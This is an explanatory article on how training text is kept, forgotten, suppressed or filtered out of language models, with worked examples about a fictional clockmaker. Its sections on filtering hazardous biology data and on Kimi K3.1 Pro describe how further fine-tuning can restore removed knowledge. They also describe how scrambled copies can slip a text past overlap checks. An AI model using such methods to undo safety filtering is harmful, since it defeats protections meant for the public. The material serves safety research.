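# Suppression and omission: can text in a training corpus fail to form a stable representation in a language model?

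## What it means for a text to be in the data and in the model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words. A document in the corpus is often not in the model in any form that anyone can get back out, although people commonly assume that it is. A model may give no sign of a document because its developers never trained on it, because training on it left almost no trace, because the trace shows only under the right prompt, or because later training taught the model not to produce it.

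### How training changes a model

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

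Training uses the same prediction. At each position in a passage, the training code looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The logarithm of that probability is the log-probability, and its negative is the loss. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The code averages the loss over a batch of text. It then uses gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each of the model's parameters (the numbers, or weights, that determine its output) would reduce the average loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. The next batch changes the same parameters again.

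Every document in the corpus adjusts the same set of numbers, so no part of the network belongs to a particular page about clockmakers or tax law. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, released six models together with 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. The weights of its 7-billion-parameter model take up 18 gigabytes, about 1,200 times less. Lossless compression of ordinary text comes nowhere near that ratio, so the weights cannot hold a full copy of the data. It is also hard to find the text that survived by inspecting the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied the weights that models use to reproduce training text and concluded that memorization is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through the network. The developers' records can therefore settle whether a text was in the corpus, but determining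 whether it is in the model takes experiments.

The point in training at which a model sees a text also matters. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction on general text. For the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, this stage covered about 22 trillion tokens, nearly all of which came after any page seen on the first day. The K2 Team then trained the model on more carefully chosen text in a shorter stage they call mid-training. Next came post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the standard version, developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then use people's preferences between pairs of responses to make the preferred kind more likely. Throughout training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. The K2 Team published 70 of them for this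 model. Checkpoints let a researcher follow a text's effect over time, while the finished model shows only the effect that remains.

### Four histories behind one wrong answer

Suppose one web page contains the sentence "The clockmaker Tovia Marrand was born in Lisbon." Marrand is fictional, and no other page mentions her. Someone asks a model where she was born, and it answers "Vienna". This could have happened in at least four ways.

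| State | What happened to the sentence | Why the answer is "Vienna" |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The developers never trained on it: they did not collect the page, a filter removed it, or their sample of the corpus missed it. | The model has learned nothing about Marrand and produces a city that suits the name or the trade. |
| Weakly represented | Training used the sentence, but the effect was too small or too short-lived. | "Lisbon" may be slightly more probable than it would otherwise be, but "Vienna" is still ahead. |
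| Stored but hard to recall | Training left a usable trace, tied to something like the original wording. | The prompt "The clockmaker Tovia Marrand was born in" brings out "Lisbon"; the plain question does not. |
| Suppressed | The model learned the fact and could give it. Later training made that answer unlikely. | The later training pushed "Lisbon" below other cities, whatever remains in the weights. |

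A model that lacks the information to answer a question often guesses instead of saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance. A confident "Vienna" is therefore very weak evidence of which row of the table applies.

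Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built a close real-world counterpart of the Marrand case. He invented 156 people, assigned each of them one of twelve birth cities, and taught most of these facts to two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. For 48 of the people, he prepared one kind of model that never had their birthplaces in its training data and another that learned them and was then trained to stop giving them as answers. This further training left the lower layers of the network frozen, so whatever they held about the birthplaces remained. Kaleem then tested how well the answers alone could separate the two kinds of model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores fell between 0.51 and 0.58, even with reworded questions. The models were small and the answers were one word long, but the result clearly shows that omission and suppression can look the same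 from a model's answers.

The two middle rows are no easier to separate. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, point out that scoring answers as right or wrong treats a fact the model lacks and a fact it fails to recall as the same error. The border between the two is also somewhat fuzzy. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained invented facts into a model one after another and found 54 cases, across repeated runs, in which it later failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, a plain statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Such a fact is stored but hard to recall, rather than weakly represented, if some prompt can turn that remaining gain into the right answer, and a failed set of questions cannot rule that out.

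People use "suppression" loosely for any text that was in the corpus and does not show in the output, which conflates three of the four states. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use "knowledge loss" in a similarly broad way. Their survey applies it to rare facts that produce too little training signal, rare facts that post-training steers a model away from, and correct but improbable tokens that the final word-picking step cuts off. This breadth suits a survey but makes diagnosis harder, because the remedies differ. More copies of the Marrand page would help if the trace is weak, and a better prompt would help if the trace is merely hard to reach. The narrow sense of suppression, in which a model learned something and later training made it unlikely in the output, keeps those cases separate. It also leaves open what happened inside the network.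 *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats the silencing of an output and the erasure of the underlying representation as separate events in separate parts of the model.

### Wording, fact and skill

When people say a page is "in" a model, they may mean that the model can reproduce the page's wording, that it can state a fact from the page, or that it does something better because it trained on the page.

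Verbatim memory is the ability to continue a passage word for word. Merullo and colleagues tested it in the usual way, by giving a model 64 tokens of a training document and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from factual knowledge, which covers associations that one can elicit from a model without it reproducing the original wording. A model can have one without the other. It might recite the Marrand page from its first line and still answer "Vienna" to a direct question, or answer "Lisbon" and be unable to reproduce a sentence of the page. Within factual knowledge, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that recognizing a correct fact and recalling it emerge at different points in training.

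A general skill depends even less on any one document. The Marrand page contributes very slightly to a model's grasp of English and of how short biographies are written, as do millions of other pages. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of 5 million pretraining documents most affected two models' responses to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, but a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, often because it showed a procedure. The method approximates the effect of retraining without a document, and the study covered only a sample of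 the corpus and three kinds of simple mathematics, but the difference between factual and mathematical questions was large.

Merullo and colleagues place verbatim recitation, factual recall and skills on a continuum rather than in three separate categories. When they removed the weight components that memorized passages relied on most, recitation dropped. Factual recall and arithmetic also got worse, while logical reasoning and answering questions from a text in the prompt held up. This suggests that factual recall and recitation share some of the same mechanisms. The claim that "the model did not retain this text" is therefore incomplete, because a page can contribute slightly to a skill even if neither its wording nor any fact from it can be recovered.

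### What counts as a stable representation

A text has formed a stable representation in a model if its effect on the model meets four requirements, each of which rules out a different error. The effect must result from the text's inclusion in training, last through later training, survive rewording, and recur when someone repeats the training.

We first need to establish that a text was in the training data, because a model can give the right answer without having trained on it. A blind guess among twelve cities will be "Lisbon" one time in twelve. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can even complete whole sequences that a filter had removed from the training data. We can address this by comparing models that trained on the text with models that did not, which Zhang, Jagielski and colleagues (2021) turned into a measure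 in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. However, the comparison shows only the effect of the text that was removed. If fifty pages gave Marrand's birthplace, removing one of them would change almost nothing, although removing all fifty might change the answer.

An effect must also last, since a model can learn a fact and soon lose it. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts in sequence, each a single statement repeated in two formats, the final model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen. Rewording a question helps distinguish knowledge of a fact from verbatim memory of a string. A model that gives "Lisbon" only after the exact words of the web page has verbatim memory, so Calderon and colleagues credit a model with knowing a fact only if it correctly answers several differently phrased questions.

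Repeatability is the requirement that people most easily forget. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small models that differed only in their seed. The models' predictions ended up close together on frequent tokens, but further apart than before training on infrequent ones. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the same family of models, reports highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, with a few outliers. The two findings are compatible because averages can agree while individual rare items differ from run to run. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows this pattern over five repeated runs, in which the number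 of removed sequences that the model could complete stayed fairly stable but the overlap between the runs was not very high. If one training run yields "Lisbon" and the next four do not, luck played a large part in the first result.

### Why a model would memorize something it met once

It is not obvious that a learning system should retain the Marrand sentence. Older accounts of machine learning treated memorizing single examples as a fault that good training suppresses in favor of general patterns. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that learning can require such memorization, and much of the later work on rare training text starts from that argument.

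His setting is classification, where a program learns to put labels on things such as pictures of birds. Each class contains many subtypes: species, poses, lighting conditions. A few are common and a great many are rare, which is what "long tail" means. In a dataset of *n* examples, many subtypes therefore turn up exactly once. Some of these are freaks that will hardly ever appear again. Others have a true frequency of around 1 in *n*, and there are enough of them that together they make up a substantial part of future cases. From one example, the program cannot tell which kind it has. If it declines to memorize the label, it protects itself against a few freaks and gets the useful rare subtypes wrong. In simplified form, Feldman's theorem reads:

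expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the program fails to fit)

The factor τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subtype that appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, where the frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and a program that does not fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%. To make this precise, Feldman says that a program has memorized a label if it gets the example right when the example is in the training data and probably would not otherwise. Zhang and colleagues' comparison for language models is based on that definition.

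The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls the theorem's application to more typical datasets unclear. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. But the theorem gives only the added error from not memorizing, and a language model may still fail to memorize and have that error. The classifiers that Feldman had in mind fit 95 to 100% of their training labels. Zhang and colleagues trained language models of about 112 million parameters for 60 passes over samples of web text, far more than large models usually get, and on one standard collection the models still predicted only 44% of their own training tokens correctly. For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive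 that a model should, after pretraining, get wrong at least the share of such facts that appeared only once in its data. If one birthday in five appears only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

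## Text left out of training, and why models sometimes reproduce it anyway

Feldman's argument about rare examples assumes that training used each of them at least once, but training often leaves some out. If a model answers "Vienna", the simplest explanation is that it was never trained on the sentence about Tovia Marrand. This is hard to establish, because a published corpus usually contains text that a given run never used, and a model can learn the same information from a document that nobody thought to look for.

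### Where text drops out

A crawler, the program that downloads web pages, may never find a page, or the site may block the crawler. Developers then use only part of what crawlers download. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the archive's size at about one petabyte. DCLM-baseline, a widely used training corpus built from Common Crawl, takes up 17 terabytes, less than 2% of the archive's size.

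Quality filters do much of this cutting. A filter scores each document, for example by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In one experiment in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), each selection rule kept about 126 million of 630 million DCLM documents, and the model trained only on that fifth. Such a rule might drop a short, clumsy page about an obscure clockmaker.

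Deduplication removes repeated text. Programs find exact copies by matching long strings, and near-copies with methods such as MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of two documents to estimate how many word sequences they share. Deduplication normally keeps one copy, so it seldom omits a text completely. It does reduce the number of exposures, or times the model trains on the text, which could fall from fifty to one for a heavily copied page.

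Developers also delete text that overlaps with benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models, because training on the questions inflates a model's score. For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team searched their training data for any sequence of eight tokens that also occurs in a benchmark item. They extended each match token by token and gave rare sequences more weight in scoring the overlap. At most 0.026% of documents matched in any dataset they had finished checking. But someone who tests a model with benchmark questions is unusually likely to ask about omitted text.

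A document that passes every filter can still be left out of training, because developers set how much of the training data comes from each source. The fraction of training tokens that comes from a source is its mixing ratio. If a 200-billion-token web archive has a mixing ratio of 5% in a run of 1 trillion tokens, the model trains on only 50 billion tokens from it, a quarter of the archive.

Some training runs use only a small part of the corpus. The models in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* trained on 33.6 billion tokens, sampled at random from the roughly 1.4 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. People would name FineWeb-Edu as their training data, but the models were not trained on roughly 98% of it. The amount was reasonable, since a common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens per parameter and the main model had 1.6 billion parameters. Other developers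 go through their data more than once. In a comparison of models with around a billion parameters, *Dolma* (2024) lists one that made two passes over 2 trillion tokens and another that trained on just over a tenth as many tokens as *Dolma*'s own model.

A checkpoint saved partway through training has not been trained on documents scheduled for later steps, even if they are in the corpus. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a search for memorized documents in a checkpoint of the model OLMo-2-1B from training step 90,000. The search covered only documents the model had been trained on by then. For that checkpoint, a page scheduled for step 100,000 counts as omitted. Only a record of the batches shows which documents in the corpus the model was trained on.

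### Searching trillions of tokens

The first step is still to search the corpus, because a text that isn't in it cannot have been in any batch. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search engines for training data build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that begins there. All the places where "Tovia Marrand was born in" occurs are therefore next to one another in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the search range, then counts the entries from first to last, inclusive, to get the number of occurrences. Finding each end takes only about 42 halvings, even in Infini-gram's index of 5 trillion tokens.

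Infini-gram needs a lot of storage, at 7 bytes per token or about 35 terabytes for that corpus, but the index can stay on disk and needs no graphics processors. Xu and colleagues reduced the storage with an FM-index, a structure from bioinformatics that keeps a compressed, rearranged version of the text and only a sample of the suffix array. It recovers the missing entries when a query needs them. Their index is 44% of the size of the text it covers. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, and counting a short string takes less than half a second.

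They then looked for test items from 24 benchmarks, cutting each item into overlapping 50-character pieces and calling it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. The highest overlap they report was up to 40%, for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. For tests of that kind, they searched for the passage the model has to read, so a match means the passage was on the web, possibly without the answer next to it.

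*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's output and finds the longest stretches of it that also occur word for word in the training data. A match can suggest where the output came from, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the string there. If there is no match, that exact string is absent from the training data.

### What an exact match misses

Small changes can hide a text from exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, which seldom contain a renamed variable. In longer snippets, each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many unrelated files share. Above 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source first was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method's.

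*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for some of this variation. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers, and it accepts matches in which a word has been replaced, added or removed. For instance, "gold medal" matches "bronze medals" with a similarity of 0.62. The number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the query, so the program builds them up one word at a time and discards any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, and it found benchmark questions in training data that exact search had missed. However, it keeps the word order of the query, so it is likely to miss a sentence that has been completely reworded.

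Such rewordings turn up often. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched training data for the open Olmo models for semantic duplicates, which are documents that pose the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. The researchers used numerical representations of meaning to find the 100 training documents closest to each item, then judged whether any was a duplicate. Most items had at least one, although duplicates made up a very small part of the corpus. Standard decontamination methods removed few of them. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, considers that comparison by meaning takes too much computation to run over trillions of tokens. It is more practical for auditing a fixed list of test questions than for deciding in general whether a text is in the data.

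Translation removes nearly all overlap in wording but can leave the content intact. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) overtrained models on translated test sets. Scores on the original tests rose, and detectors that rely on text overlap did not flag the contamination. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that four models given increasing amounts of benchmark material in Arabic all improved on the English version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Both studies used concentrated test material, and one foreign-language page in an ordinary corpus would have a much smaller effect. Even so, if a Portuguese newspaper had once reported that Marrand "nasceu em Lisboa", a search for the English sentence would miss it, but the model might still have a source for "Lisbon".

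### Removing a whole subject

A developer who wants a model to lack a body of knowledge has to find the relevant documents, however they are worded. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on biology that could have dangerous uses, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Other open studies of the time had filtered data for models of under 2 billion parameters. Companies that mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed.

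The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject. A plain text search then kept every pretraining document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was 91.58% of them. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled examples processed the remaining documents and removed those it scored as too close to the target. Because the classifier processed only a small part of the corpus, it needed less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

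The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion tokens in a final stage with more instructional and specialist material. For the "strong filter" version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the term search caught, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. For the "weak filter" version, they filtered the pretraining data in the same way but used both the term search and the classifier on the final-stage data, which removed 4.96% of it. Both versions also lost a good deal of harmless biology text, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to miss as little of the target text as possible. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text a second time so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

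O'Brien and colleagues measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, in which they compared the probability the model gave each option, without ever showing it the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version and below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and text comprehension unrelated to biology.

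The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models protected by existing post-training methods. The difference was even clearer when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the target subject. These results are what one would expect if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, while filtering keeps most of that knowledge from getting there.

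O'Brien and colleagues wrote false documents about the filtered subject, expecting that training on them would make the filtered models less accurate. The models' test scores often rose instead. False documents should not teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit remaining weaknesses in the tests. A modest rise in a test score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the missing content.

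Filtered models can also answer from information in the prompt. The team produced 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They had not learned the facts in training, but they had learned from the rest of the corpus how to draw an answer from a technical passage. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, and models that combined it with filtering were more resistant. Nothing the team tried withstood further training and a supplied abstract together. Anyone diagnosing an omission should therefore switch off the model's search tools first, because a correct answer from a retrieved page is not evidence about the training data.

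### Removing a skill

The Chinese company Moonshot got a much smaller effect from a similar measure. On October 23, 2026, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. The launch post on the Kimi blog calls it a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security-related material in the mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

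Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's in-house hacking test, while the released one solved 81% and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The new round of training therefore raised the score by about 57 points with the security material and about 48 points without it.

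So much probably remained for two reasons. First, Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, so anything K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining was already in the weights. Second, finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on reading code, following its logic and testing guesses, all of which ordinary programming tasks teach. The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between factual and mathematical questions supports this second reason. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, tested mainly factual knowledge and filtered data throughout training. Moonshot's figures do not show how much each of these differences contributed.

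### Completing text that someone deleted

Both of these filters removed text by subject. Deleting particular strings has a different result, which *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, by Ken Ziyu Liu, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues at Google and Stanford, measures most directly. The team first trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. It did for 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. The team deleted those sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch on the remainder, and repeated the test.

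They tried four filters. The mildest deleted a stretch of text only if it matched all 50 tokens of a memorized sequence. The other three deleted any 50-token stretch that shared an *n*-gram, a run of *n* consecutive tokens, with one of the sequences, where *n* was 20, 10 or 5. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Overlap that triggered deletion | Training tokens left | Deleted sequences that the new model still completed |
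|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40% |
| Any 20 in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Any 10 in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Any 5 in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

After the exact deletion, the new model could still reproduce about 60,000 sequences that no longer occurred in its data. The share was similar in the three larger models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, and somewhat higher, at 48%, in the smallest. Only the strictest filter reduced the share to about 1%, and it deleted nearly a third of the corpus because many unrelated documents have some five-token sequence in common. That would be a lot of data to lose to keep a particular set of passages out of a model.

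Much of the text that survived exists in many slightly different versions. The researchers picked a few of the surviving sequences at random and, for each one, found passages in the training data that differed from it by fewer than 20 token edits. One sequence quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the data still contained copies with an ellipsis or different capitalization. Others came from website templates, such as pages that give the same paragraph about family history for thousands of surnames. A model that has seen the template hundreds of times can fill in a name from the prompt without having seen that page.

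As the filters became stricter, quotations dropped out and patterns such as the alphabet, multiplication tables and lists of consecutive dates remained. The team confirmed the shift by giving the same prompts to models trained on different data. The stricter the filter, the more of the surviving sequences these models could also complete, which suggests that models could complete them from the pattern without having memorized a specific document. The researchers found no case in which a model recreated a distinctive text with nothing similar to draw on. Verbatim completion of a long passage with unusual wording is still strong evidence that training included the text or something very close to it.

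A second experiment took the opposite approach. The researchers took passages too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article and part of a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. They replaced many of the tokens in some copies with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes how software splits words into tokens. By design, no copy contained a long run of tokens from the original. After further training on these copies, in some cases for only about ten steps, models could reproduce the intact passage. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters did so when half the tokens in each copy were random. Cutting a passage into short overlapping pieces worked much less well, and larger models generally succeeded more often than small ones. Such data would not arise by accident, but someone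 could use it to get a text past an overlap check.

These results undermine the usual definition of being "in" the training data, which counts a text as included if a passage of a given length from it appears there word for word. Requiring a long match misses near-copies that teach a model the same passage, while requiring only a short one counts documents that share nothing but a stock phrase. This also causes problems for membership inference, which tries to guess from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data, because scoring the guess requires a correct answer. Requests to remove a text are affected too. Researchers judge other ways of making a model forget a text against retraining without it, but Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that even a retrained model may still produce the text.

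A model can therefore learn the content of a string that was omitted from its training data. If the developers delete the page about Marrand, the model can still learn her birthplace from any reworded copy or translation that remains. The fact is omitted only if no training document conveys it in any form, and a search for the exact string cannot establish that. Removing a page does remove a fact that appears nowhere else, but there may be no practical way to leave out a well-known quotation or a common skill.

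## How a model learns from one exposure and then forgets

Suppose the developers kept the Marrand page and trained on it once. If the page is 500 tokens long, it makes up about one eight-thousandth of a batch of 4 million tokens, so it has very little influence on that training step. The step still makes "Lisbon" slightly more probable after "Tovia Marrand was born in". Later steps adjust the same weights to suit other texts, which gradually undoes the gain. If the birthplace appears again in training, the new gain adds to whatever remains of the old one. How much the model retains therefore depends on the size of each gain and how much of it fades before the next exposure.

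### Inserting invented facts into a real training run

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both the learning and the forgetting. They used OLMo, a family of models whose developers published the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. The researchers could therefore resume training from a checkpoint and continue almost as in the original run, but with some text of their own added.

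That text consisted of 120 passages written by GPT-4 about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The researchers inserted 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical wording, and the last 40 ten times with a new paraphrase each time. They left 100 training steps between insertions. After 1,000 steps, they went back to ordinary data for another 1,500 and tracked what happened to the new knowledge.

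Each passage came with 15 test sentences that ended in a short phrase, such as a name. Five were copied from the passage, five were reworded, and five required combining several of its statements. At each step, the researchers recorded the log-probability the model gave the final phrase. This measure detects changes too small to alter the model's answer to a question.

The log-probability jumped after each insertion and then fell. The jump was largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. It took several steps to develop fully, because the optimizer, the program that updates the weights, carries part of each adjustment over into the following steps. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest value within 50 steps of each exposure. They call the size of the jump *effectivity*:

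effectivity = log-probability at the peak − log-probability just before the exposure

Effectivity was higher in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion, but it did not improve as training went on. Checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same amount from a new passage, even when all three used the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights). Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training helps mainly because the model is exposed to more facts more often, rather than because it gets better at learning each one.

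### How the gain fades

*Retainability* is the share of the total gain that is left some number of steps after the last peak:

retainability = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first exposure) ÷ (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

If a phrase starts at −8, peaks at −5 and later drops to −6.5, its retainability is 50%. It would be 0% if the phrase dropped all the way back to −8.

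The loss was fast at first and then slowed. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, average retainability fell in nearly a straight line:

change in retainability ≈ −*a* × log(later step ÷ earlier step)

The decay constant *a* measures how steep the line is. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, it was 0.25 for sentences copied from passages that were repeated identically. With base-10 logarithms, the model lost 25 percentage points of the original gain each time the number of steps since the peak grew tenfold. The constant was 0.21 for passages that the researchers had paraphrased. Identical copies produced larger gains that faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two kinds of passage had gained about the same amount.

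Forgetting was slower at the latest checkpoint, where the constant for identical copies was 0.20, because developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of training. When the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate, forgetting was no longer slower at the latest one. Smaller batches made forgetting faster. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, the constant at the middle checkpoint rose from 0.25 to 0.31, although each exposure also produced a larger initial gain.

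### The learnability threshold

If the straight line continues, it eventually reaches zero. Write *T* for the number of steps at which this happens. The formula for the decline then gives the share of the gain left after *t* steps:

retainability after *t* steps = *a* × log(*T* ÷ *t*)

When a fact recurs at intervals shorter than *T*, the model still retains some of what it learned from the previous exposure, but at longer intervals it has lost all of it by the next exposure, however many exposures there are. Chang and colleagues call *T* the *learnability threshold* and propose it as a reason why models fail to learn rare facts even after very long training.

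They list their estimates of the zero point in "log(Tokens)" without giving the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits their other results. For identical copies at the middle checkpoint, the value is 11.02. With natural logarithms, that would be about 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single batch, and the gain would be gone before the next step. In the measurements, much of the gain lasted for hundreds of steps. With base 10, the value is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The researchers also write that smaller batches shortened the estimates "by dozens of times", and the drop from 11.02 to 9.45 is a factor of 37 in base 10 but less than 5 with natural logarithms. Finally, base 10 puts the fitted line at about 1.1 one step after the peak, close to the 1.0 it should be, while natural logarithms would put it at 2.5.

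In this version of the example, Marrand has become better known, and her birthplace appears every 1,000 steps in a run of 500,000 steps, or about 2.1 trillion tokens. The birthplace of her rival Anselm Dray, Porto, appears every 50,000 steps. If each exposure adds 1 unit of log-probability, *a* is 0.25 and *T* is 25,000 steps, then 35% of a gain is left after 1,000 steps (0.25 × log 25) and nothing is left after 50,000 steps.

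| Exposure | Marrand: gain just before | Marrand: gain just after | Dray: gain just before | Dray: gain just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.35 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4th | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Much later | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.00 |

Dray's birthplace gets ten exposures in this run, as many as the repeated passages got in the experiment, but they are too far apart to build on one another. Doubling the length of the run would double the exposures without changing the result. The gain for Marrand's birthplace does build up, but it levels off because the loss between exposures grows until it equals the gain from each one. A lasting gain of 0.54 would raise the probability of "Lisbon" from 1% to only 1.7%. If the gain from each exposure faded separately, instead of the total fading as one, about 2.4 units would remain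 and the probability would reach roughly 11%. "Vienna" could still be more probable in both cases. Learning builds up only if the gap between exposures is shorter than the threshold, but even then the model may not give the right answer. Chang and colleagues did not test how much gain a model needs before it produces a fact.

The example also spaces the exposures evenly, which real training does not. Developers shuffle their data, so a fact with an average gap of 50,000 steps will sometimes appear twice in quick succession. If the gaps are random, about 39% of them will be shorter than 25,000 steps. A model can therefore retain a rare fact in one run and forget it in another run on the same corpus, depending on when the exposures occur.

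### How far to trust the threshold

The 25,000-step figure is an extrapolation. Chang and colleagues tracked the forgetting for about 1,500 steps, where their line still shows roughly 30% of the gain remaining, and extended the line to almost 17 times that distance. They note that the true threshold may differ from the estimated zero point and probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the data. Their estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the type of test sentence and whether the wording varied.

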